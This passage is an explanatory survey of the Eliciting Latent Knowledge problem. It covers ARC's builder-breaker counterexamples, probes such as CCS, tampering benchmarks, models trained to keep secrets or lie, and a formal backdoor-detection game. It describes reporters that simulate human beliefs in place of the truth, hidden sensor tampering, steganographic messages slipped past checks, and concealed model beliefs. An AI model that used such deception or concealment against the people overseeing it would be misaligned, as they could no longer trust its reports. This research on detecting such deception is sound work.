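Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels are perfect. They expect that a strategy that favored the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a few errors. They also suggest ways to reduce errors, such as penalizing an answer only when people are confident that a particular alternative is better. They think an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with enough care. This is a reason to study perfect data first, but they don't calculate how many errors any strategy could tolerate.

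### Better answers to train on

In the next round, the builder has one person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

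The breaker replaces the simulated observer with a better one, who uses the same human Bayes net but checks all hundred weaknesses. A reporter that simulates this observer misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and in that case the direct translator also fails, so training again gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. After training, the AI may exploit a fact about transistors that appears nowhere in the human net, and this reporter won't report it. The argument is fairly tight within the test case, although it assumes that the reporter can do the extra inference well enough.

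The builder then tries to expand the human net. AI assistants help people make discoveries, and people use the new knowledge to operate the vault and label the results. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and the iterated amplification described earlier. Christiano and colleagues assume that these proposals work, because they think the strategy would fail even then.

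Their counterexample is that gradient descent may learn some things with far less computation than science requires. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain to people why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model could take much more computation to train. A solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than training the original AI takes, so people might reach that limit before they understood everything the predictor had learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within the limit would then pass training and still miss some tampering.

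This counterexample, discussed earlier in connection with the burden of proof, is plausible but not proven. The protein comparison supports it.

If gradient descent is effective enough, people could use it to improve their own net. This is a form of the imitative generalization described earlier. They would adopt whichever change let them make the best predictions, and then label the videos. Ideally, the change would add facts about transistors and leave their concepts of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

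The breaker answers that the best net may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. One example is the model made only of atoms in Christiano's earlier story. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about the spread of ideas, without representing anyone's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about messy models that people have no words for. People could use such a net to predict the video but not to label where the diamond is.

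This mismatch creates a narrower problem called ontology identification, which is to find the correspondence between the AI's variables and the human ones. People might recognize the right correspondence once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but only a few years to find ourselves in it. But the researchers couldn't describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for every possible net. They also weren't sure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

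A commenter on ARC's announcement proposed an exact way to match the two nets. It measures the distance between a state in the AI's model and a state in the human model by how differently the two models predict future observations, whatever actions follow. People could then judge an unfamiliar state by the familiar states closest to it. Another participant replied by imagining the camera connected to a box that simulates the human model. The tampered state would then produce exactly the observations that people expect from a safe vault, so its distance from the safe state would be zero.

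Other researchers suggested collecting more evidence instead. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers keeping some sensors secret from the AI and showing their readings to the people who label the data. The human simulator could learn to predict those readings too, perhaps after working out where the sensors are.

Another suggestion was to have an AI design an experiment that would expose any tampering. However, the experiment could itself tamper with an untouched vault and produce suspicious evidence. The builder might therefore trust only short experiments, on the theory that undoing a deception takes fewer steps than creating one. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to expose. If N is 10, the tampering takes 200 steps and exposing it takes 10, so the test works. If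 N is 200, exposing the tampering takes 200 steps, while someone could fake suspicious evidence in an untouched vault in little more than 100, so the most thoroughly compromised vault would look the safest. The Center claims only that such failures are possible, and leaves it to the builder to show that they aren't.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since both reporters can answer every training question correctly, Christiano and colleagues next look for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator. Training would then minimize

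error on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. If neither reporter makes errors, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator, and the breaker looks for a predictor that makes it larger.

**Complexity.** For a large enough predictor, a human simulator is simpler than a direct translator. The simulator has to contain the whole human net, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions may have to get longer as the predictor's net grows. If the predictor describes the world in terms of fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then molecules, then solid objects, before it can count the people in a room.

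Christiano and colleagues make this more exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbors. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and from these counts they infer objects that sit still, flicker or move diagonally. A direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes less and less space relative to the translator as that number grows. The translator also takes longer to check every cell as the objects get bigger.

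This comes closer to a proof than any of their other counterexamples to a penalty. They write both reporters as short programs and assume only the growth rates. The assumption about size could fail if the large patterns were regular enough to have short descriptions.

**Computation time.** The predictor has already done its inference, so the direct translator might just look up an answer, while the human simulator has to run inference through the human net. The breaker again makes the predictor's net enormous, say 10¹³ variables. Even a quick look at each variable then takes a lot of computation, and inference in the human net might take less. The builder could add training questions that require very hard inference. Some of these would not help, because neither reporter may be able to answer a question that depends on decrypting a message. Christiano and colleagues concede that a clever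 choice of questions might still give the direct translator a large enough advantage, so the breaker hasn't clearly won this round.

**Downstream variables.** The predictor calculates the video after the events that cause it. The builder can therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator needs the rest of the video, because the rip would change what people believe.

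The breaker responds with a reporter that stops even earlier. It answers "yes" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. Consider a robber who first hacks the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the hack is in place, nobody will notice a theft, though it's still uncertain whether one will happen. The new reporter can stop there, while an honest one has to keep calculating. The penalty could therefore reward the wrong behavior, but the breaker also has to assume that the shortcut saves time on some of the training data.

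**Dependence on one predictor.** The builder penalizes reporters that work with many predictors, because a direct translator only works with a particular one. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce nonsense if someone rearranged them. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The breaker responds by adding a spot check to the human simulator, so that it also produces nonsense unless the predictor is the expected one. The simulator then has to store a description of the predictor, which takes little space if the predictor is, for example, a short list of physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

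The last penalty checks consistency by comparing answers across many situations. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some plans include an innocent-looking pattern of memory access, X. The predictor correctly puts the chance that X leads to successful camera tampering at 49%, while people put it at 1%. Both put the chance of stopping the robber at 1%. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of cases with X, while people expect about 2%.

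The human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor's videos but uses the human net to explain those videos. People consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely, so it reports 25% for tampering and 25% for a safe diamond. It reports both together in less than 1% of cases, although two independent events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond, with both together in about 0.5% of cases, as expected if the two were independent. A penalty on the unexplained negative correlation would therefore favor the direct translator.

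A reporter could avoid this penalty by starting with the human simulator's answers and adjusting them until the telltale correlations disappear. To know how to adjust them, it needs to find where the human net is wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N would take almost no computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still work. But because the human net contains real errors, an honest reporter may look less consistent than one that adjusts its answers to pass the check.

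After these rounds, they no longer thought the main difficulty was finding any penalty that favors the direct translator, since several penalties seemed to handle the simplest cases. They were most excited about looking at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model is, while a human simulator searches for a story that people will find coherent. They couldn't yet say exactly what a "reason" was or how training should use one.

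*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that if a powerful AI has to be deployed without a solution, developers should train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan if even one of them reports tampering.

### What it means for the model to know

The breaker has to meet the three conditions given earlier because a reporter that is merely mistaken doesn't count as a failure of ELK. Christiano and colleagues suggest evidence for each condition. To show that the model understands the question, it is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify the words. For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should be about something concrete and the case should be clear. Swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is less clear. The best evidence that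 the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

Requiring counterexamples to be unambiguous excludes many philosophical puzzles. If people believed that bad air, or "miasma", caused the flu and an AI knew about viruses, no answer about miasma would make a convincing counterexample. ARC had no precise definition of "unambiguous". It was more comfortable using its definitions to judge particular counterexamples than stating the definitions formally, according to a reply on its behalf in the discussion of its announcement.

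An appendix states the problem more carefully. It begins with an ordinary AI, defined by an architecture, a measure of error and a training algorithm. The builder may change the architecture and the training, but must use a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do the original task about as well. When someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Once people agree on what counts as "similar", they can measure speed, computation and performance, but it is much harder to check whether the model "knows" something.

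Christiano and colleagues list seven signs that a model knows the answer to a question. Four concern the question: it is about a real thing, the two answers are very different, people roughly understand the thing's observable effects, and the AI understands how people talk about it. The other three concern the model's performance. The fact must matter to the original task. Some feature of the model's computation must reduce the model's error by reliably tracking the fact. And on the input in question, the model's output must have much lower error than it would if the wrong answer were true.

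On this account, a model knows a fact if it uses the fact to perform better. Nobody has to decide whether the model has beliefs in the human sense, and unused information doesn't count. But the last sign gives a strange result for the table's plan that nobody can follow. The predictor knows that the camera has been compromised, because if the camera were really showing the room, the video would show an empty pedestal and the prediction would be wrong. But the camera replays its old picture whether or not the diamond is there, so the prediction would be just as good if the diamond had stayed. A strict reading of this sign therefore suggests that the predictor doesn't know the diamond is gone.

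*Is ELK enough?*, a post based on work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a "lazy" predictor that makes this a practical problem. Once the sensors show only fake data, the real diamond's position no longer affects any prediction, so the predictor stops tracking it and reuses its diamond variable for the fake one. Even a perfect direct translator would then report that the diamond is in the vault. People could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But in another example, the plan builds a smarter AI, and the predictor can tell only that the video will look normal whatever that AI does. People would then need to ask about the new AI, and there might always be another question they hadn't thought of.

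A commenter objected that an AI can't use a fact against people if it doesn't know the fact. The reply was that the planner, the part of the system that chooses the plan, might know more than the predictor. After further discussion, the post's author accepted that the examples wouldn't apply if the reporter could also see the planner's calculations. The objection revealed that the ELK problem statement is missing this condition.

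Christiano and colleagues don't offer the seven signs as a definition of knowledge. They say that a model might know something without showing all seven, and that a builder could still argue that a model showing all seven didn't really know it. They also have no test for whether an arbitrary model shows the signs. An outsider therefore can't use the list as a rule for deciding a close round.

Friedl and colleagues do give an exact rule. An answer is honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes can therefore make a false call honestly. But the definition takes the agent's model as given and doesn't explain how to find it inside a neural network. It also assumes that the agent and its questioners use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge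 that if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to a diamond, it's unclear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

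## What others made of the latent-knowledge problem

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ELK strategies, which tested whether people outside the organization could play the builder-breaker game. Other researchers have since built datasets and models whose hidden answers they already know, so that anyone can measure how well a method finds those answers. A few have tried to state ELK mathematically.

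### The ELK prize

The contest awarded prizes for proposals that fell short of a full solution. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists nine features of the existing counterexamples. For instance, the AI's model of the world may be arbitrarily larger than the human one, and after tampering, there may be no further action that would reveal a problem. An entry earned at least $5,000 if it worked in a world with all nine features, so the breaker would need something new to defeat it. ARC reserved $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

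The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won a $50,000 prize. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and they converged more than ARC had expected.

The most popular winning idea, credited to 16 entries, was to train a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help more than answers that only reflect what people would believe. The first counterexample was steganography, or hiding information in innocent-looking text. A reporter can pass on facts through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so entries defeated by steganography received only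 an honorable mention. Some entrants restricted the reporter to short answers and checked them for consistency. To defeat these entries, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in details that observations don't determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The entries won prizes because this was a substantial new assumption.

Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then a safe diamond, while a direct translator gives nearly the same answer every time. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the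 stored text but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers jump instead.

Three entries proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only small updates to stay honest. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire a second, very different way of modeling the world. The reporter would then have to learn a whole new translation at once, and simulating a human could be easier than that.

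Some entrants hoped to recognize a human simulator by how easily someone could adapt it to predict human behavior. ARC answered with a counterexample from cryptography, in which the simulator could be obfuscated so that it would be useless for anything except answering questions. The extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behavior.

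ARC decided every case itself. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. In one group of entries, the reporter chose which parts of the predictor to read. The counterexample had the same structure as one in the original report but was not technically the same, so it was unclear whether it counted as new. ARC did not have to decide this for most of these entries, because they had other components that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat. The contest therefore showed that outsiders could make good moves in the game, but not that they could judge the results. It may not have been meant to test either, since according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

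### Questions with known answers

A solution to ELK has to work in every plausible case, add little to the cost of training, and cover facts that people can't check. Experimenters can't score answers that nobody can check, so they use questions they can answer and hide the answers from the method.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the activations, assigns them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Training minimizes

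(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them toward 0, so the probe can't assign 0.5 to everything. Training uses no labels for which answers are right. The probe only sorts the answers into two groups, and Burns and colleagues scored it by whichever way of labeling the groups was more accurate.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also showed the models wrong answers to mislead them. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate on that model.

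In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues in effect played the breaker by showing that CCS's training objective can't distinguish knowledge from any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, makes both terms of the objective zero.

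This proves only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues checked whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A probe that predicts Alice's opinion is much like the human simulator. The breaker's story had existed only on paper, and this work adds an experiment that other people can repeat.

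Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that have the knowledge to answer correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error if it contains Bob. In the addition task, a model prompted with Bob's name labels a sum true only when its first digit is one too high, so it labels 12 + 34 = 56 true. They made 96 quirky models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

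In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. The training data did not determine whether the probe would learn the truth or what the model was about to say. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which closed about three quarters of the gap. CCS closed 54% of it, and only 15% when its training data included all the questions. A detector that flags unusual activations distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

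These results are encouraging, but nothing in the models' training rewarded hiding information from a probe, and Bob's errors followed simple rules. Probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answers, so success also depended on choosing the right layer.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, stayed closest to the SmartVault. One of their four datasets consists of short programs in which a vault contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each take actions. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but all three measurements are still positive, because the robber leaves an equally hard rock and other lines of code fake the shine and the contents.

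The method receives a trusted set of programs without tampering and an untrusted set in which 10% of the programs are fakes like this one, with no labels to identify them. It succeeds if it ranks programs where the diamond is safe above the fakes. Four techniques beat the simple baselines. In another dataset, the measurements are test cases for a piece of code. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The simple baselines beat most of the specialized techniques on this dataset, and all of them did much worse than a model trained on the true labels. The results were better on the diamond dataset, which Roger and colleagues describe as their least realistic, than on the code dataset, which they describe as the closest to a problem that developers would soon face.

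### Models that keep secrets

Newer testbeds use chatbots that conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Later that year, their *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* added a model that follows encoded instructions and one that acts as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret, using whatever information the elicitation method extracts.

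In the gender version, the auditor guesses once between two possibilities, as the adversary does in the two-message game for encryption. Anyone can check who won, but the auditor faces only a few models that the experimenters have already trained, while a security definition covers every efficient adversary.

The best methods worked without looking inside the model, although ARC had told contestants that they would probably need to. One method starts the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and lets the model finish the sentence. Such methods probably worked because these models could already put their secrets into words and had only learned to withhold them, whereas ELK's predictor may know things it has never expressed in human language.

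Other recent work uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that a model encodes but doesn't state. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding such facts in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned whether the models in such tests are lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They examined seven families of publicly available models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, one of Cywiński and colleagues' models had learned to treat the user as female, but in new situations it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

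Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Doubling this figure and subtracting 1 gives the detector's advantage in the cryptographic sense.

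Three of Cooney and colleagues' detectors don't read the chain of thought. On models that were simply told to lie, these had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, an advantage of 0.62 to 0.70. On the trained models, two of them fell to 0.52 and 0.50, close to guessing, and a new probe fell to 0.65, an advantage of 0.30. A language model that judged the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the belief, which favors this judge.

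They acknowledge that the selection is hard to avoid. To show that a model believes what it denies, experimenters need a way to detect the belief, so a testbed can contain only lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting. Worst-case ELK also covers lies that nobody can detect yet. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among many, but are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence.

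### Mathematical versions

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem statement into a definition. A training strategy consists of an objective, a way of collecting data and a training algorithm. The objective may depend only on what the developers can observe. The strategy solves ELK if it produces an agent that answers questions honestly, even about things the developers can't observe, and still performs its original task optimally however the environment changes.

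They also proved that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers encourages honesty during training. But their impossibility theorem showed that an agent trained this way may still simulate the evaluator.

This definition keeps ELK's requirement of a guarantee but drops its limit on computation. A strategy qualifies no matter how much computation it uses, and the agents reason perfectly from their models of the world. Many of ARC's counterexamples depend on one reporter needing less computation than another, so they can't be expressed under this definition. It also leaves out ontology identification, because the agent and the developers share variables.

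*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that people have a linear translation from the AI's features to their own, which is roughly what a solution to ELK would provide. It represents each possible course of events as a list of numbers giving the strength of each feature. If people understand only some of these lists, their feedback determines how to judge the rest if and only if each of the rest is a weighted sum of the ones they understand. Suppose the features are an open door, a photo over the camera lens and corrupted camera memory. If the third number is 0 for every plan that people understand, it is also 0 in any weighted sum of those lists, so their feedback can't determine how to judge a plan that corrupts the memory.

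*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's variable determines another's. For example, a biased coin is flipped in two long batches. Bob's variable is the coin's approximate bias, which he can work out from either batch alone. Alice's variable can be anything that makes the batches independent once she knows it. The paper's theorem implies that Alice's variable determines Bob's, at least approximately.

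ARC assumed that a translation between the AI's variables and the human ones exists, and a theorem of this kind would help justify that assumption. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the translation or to make training produce it. It also requires that Bob can recover his variable from every part of the data. This condition fails in the case ELK is about, because a hacked camera no longer shows whether the diamond is in the room.

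### Shared words and different winning conditions

The table compares how the main versions treat ELK's three requirements.

| Version | Works in the worst case | Adds little cost | Covers facts people can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Dropped | No stated limit, but probes are cheap | Dropped |
| Mallen and colleagues | Dropped | No stated limit, but probes are cheap | Imitated by training only on easy questions |
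| Roger and colleagues | Dropped | No stated limit | Imitated by withholding labels |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Dropped | No stated limit | Dropped |
| Cooney and colleagues | Dropped | No stated limit | Dropped |
| Friedl and colleagues | Kept | Dropped | Kept, if people and the AI share variables |

On a pessimistic reading, researchers adopted ELK's vocabulary but not its winning condition. Every version with a numerical score drops the worst-case requirement, and a high score on any of them would leave ARC's problem unsolved. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, that could be measured with public benchmarks. They named ELK, by contrast, as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Friedl and colleagues, writing more than four years after the original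 report, thought the field still lacked a precise framework for the problem.

A more favorable reading is that a shared problem with scorable versions is already useful, because researchers can correct one another. Farquhar and colleagues found a basic flaw in CCS within about a year. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others had reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues reran it, found an error in the code that set its threshold, and got 73.2% instead. Researchers also reuse the testbeds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies, to study how much access an auditor needs. Reuse also spreads a testbed's faults, though. Cooney and colleagues found unreliable labels in the "harm pressure" examples from Liars' Bench, which the audit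 study uses to test whether detectors recognize new kinds of lie.

The favorable reading is right about the breaker's half of the game. A method that fails on Bob's questions or learns to detect bananas doesn't work in the worst case, however plausible or implausible the scenario is. The builder gains much less from a success, because the experimenters chose the cases in advance. Cooney and colleagues suggest partly remedying this by having one team train models to fool the detectors while another tries to catch them.

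## The backdoor defense game and its solution for an unlimited defender

The scorable versions of ELK dropped the worst-case requirement, but ARC kept it in a game about a narrower problem, telling whether a given input triggers a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) states the rules exactly and works out, up to a constant factor, how often the best possible defender wins.

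### The moves

The players agree on a class of functions that label each n-bit string 0 or 1, and on a number ε that limits how much a backdoor may change a function.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D gives the trigger t.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses a backdoored function g from the class. The choice is valid if g(t) differs from f(t), while g and f differ on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
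4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or g with the trigger t.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. They win by accepting f or rejecting g, and they also win if they received g and it wasn't valid.

The defender gets a full description of the function and an oracle that supplies random inputs from D, labeled by that function. If the function is g, the labels also come from g, so the defender never sees f.

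A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. This has the same logical form as the builder's claim about alignment proposals, but it replaces "every plausible world" with "every distribution and every pair of functions in the class", so no one has to judge which worlds are plausible. Unlike in the two-message game for encryption, the defender guesses the coin and should almost always be right; a confidence of 99% corresponds to an advantage of 0.98.

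In the earlier interval example, f labels everything 0 and the trigger is 0.2. With ε at 0.001, the attacker can choose a g that labels only the numbers from 0.1995 to 0.2005 as 1. A defender who receives g and 0.2 sees that the input lies inside g's only interval of 1s. An ordinary input would land there once in a thousand times, so the defender rejects 0.2.

ARC justifies restricting outputs to 0 and 1 by imagining that someone reads a model's output one bit at a time. Christiano and colleagues also suggest a version for functions with numerical outputs, in which the average squared difference between f and g is at most ε but their outputs on the trigger differ by at least 1.

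### Reasons for the rules

The defender receives a particular input because the task can be hopeless without one, as earlier work had shown how to build backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect by examining the model alone. Checking each input as it arrives is enough if the attacker can modify the model only once, because the checks are like a change the defender makes to the model afterwards.

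Both functions must come from the agreed class, which limits the attacker. For example, if the class is threshold functions, the original threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the attacker can move the threshold only as far as 0.49 or 0.51. They then have a valid backdoor only if the trigger falls between those numbers, which happens 2% of the time. A defender who accepts every function loses only if this happens and the coin also picks g, so they win 99% of games.

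The two conditions on g rule out two easy wins for the attacker. If g could agree with f on the trigger, the attacker could hand back f unchanged, and the defender would have to guess between two identical cases. If g could differ from f on any number of inputs, the attacker could reverse every label, provided the class contains the reversed function, and the defender could not tell which function was the original. That reversal would also be obvious to anyone who used the function.

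Letting the attacker choose f and D is a worst-case assumption. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* justifies it on the grounds that people may not be able to assume much about the well-behaved model that a dangerous one resembles.

The most important rule is that the trigger is random. ARC points out that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input where they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could do no better than chance. The order of moves also matters, because an attacker who saw a random trigger before choosing f could use a similar strategy.

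Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which each function marks exactly one input, labeling it 1 and all the others 0. No function labels two inputs 1, so the VC dimension is only 1. Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, all equally likely. An attacker who already knows the trigger chooses an f that marks the trigger and a g that marks some other random input. The two functions differ on only two of the million or so inputs. Whether the coin picks f or g, the defender receives a function that marks one random input, along with another random input. A small adjustment handles the rare cases where two random inputs coincide. No method can therefore win more than half the time, even though this is one of the simplest classes.

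The attacker has won by *removing* a backdoor, since the original function was the one that treated the trigger specially. Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f first, so f almost certainly marks some input other than the trigger. The only valid g is then the function that marks the trigger. The defender can reject whenever the function labels the given input 1, and this fails about once in a million games.

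The random trigger is still an artificial restriction. ARC describes it as a simple stand-in for whatever distinguishes a deceptive model from a well-behaved one, which is harder to define.

### How often the best defender wins

Write d for the VC dimension of the class. The main theorem for a defender with unlimited computing time is that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ(d·ε) stands for a quantity that lies between two constant multiples of d·ε when d is large. The ½ is there because the defender can always guess. The proof gives explicit constants: some defense fails with probability at most 15·d·ε, and against any defense some attack succeeds with probability at least ½·(d − 1)·ε, until both reach the 50% of pure guessing. When d is 10 and ε is 0.00001, the best defender therefore fails somewhere between 0.0045% and 0.15% of the time. When ε is 0.1, they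 fail at least 45% of the time.

As its VC dimension d grows, a class is thus defendable with confidence approaching 100% exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. VC dimension also determines whether a class is PAC learnable, although the definition of the game doesn't involve learning.

In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk about these results, Hilton (2024) called the unlimited defender "in some sense an unrealistic assumption". He thinks the case is worth studying because people can sometimes approximate a very computationally intensive algorithm with one that needs less computation.

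### The attack

The attack uses a shattered set of d inputs, meaning a set that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker picks one of these inputs, s. The distribution D gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε and gives s the rest. The attacker then picks an f that labels s as 0 and labels each of the other inputs by a coin toss. The class contains such an f because the set is shattered.

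If the trigger is one of the d − 1 rare inputs, the attacker reverses only that input's label. Shattering guarantees that the class also contains the resulting function g, which is valid because it differs from f with probability exactly ε. The labels of f were chosen by coin toss, so they still look random after one is reversed. The defender sees random labels and a rare input whether it receives f or g, so it has no basis for a decision. If the trigger is s, the attacker returns f unchanged, which isn't valid.

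The defender therefore always wins by accepting when the input is s, and can only guess on any other input. The rare inputs have total probability (d − 1)·ε, and the defender loses half of the games in which one of them comes up. With d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, the nine rare inputs have a total probability of 0.00009, so the defender loses 0.0045% of the time. If ε is as large as 1/9, the attacker can leave out s, and the defender then has to guess in every game.

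The attacker chooses a particular f in the definition, but f is random in this argument. The result still holds, because a defender who loses a certain share of games on average over f must lose at least that share for some particular f.

The functions in this attack behave like a table of unrelated facts. Knowing nine entries doesn't help you check the tenth, so an attacker can alter an entry without making it look out of place.

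### The defense by relearning

The defender's task would be easy if they knew f's label for the input they were given. They could compare it with the label from the function they received and reject if the two differed. They don't have f, but they can try to predict its label from examples. If the function they received is g, the examples have g's labels, which are nearly always the same as f's.

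The defense needs a good way to predict an input's label from other labeled inputs, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already found. Their algorithm takes m − 1 random labeled inputs, predicts the label of another random input, and is wrong with probability at most d/m, for every distribution and every function in the class.

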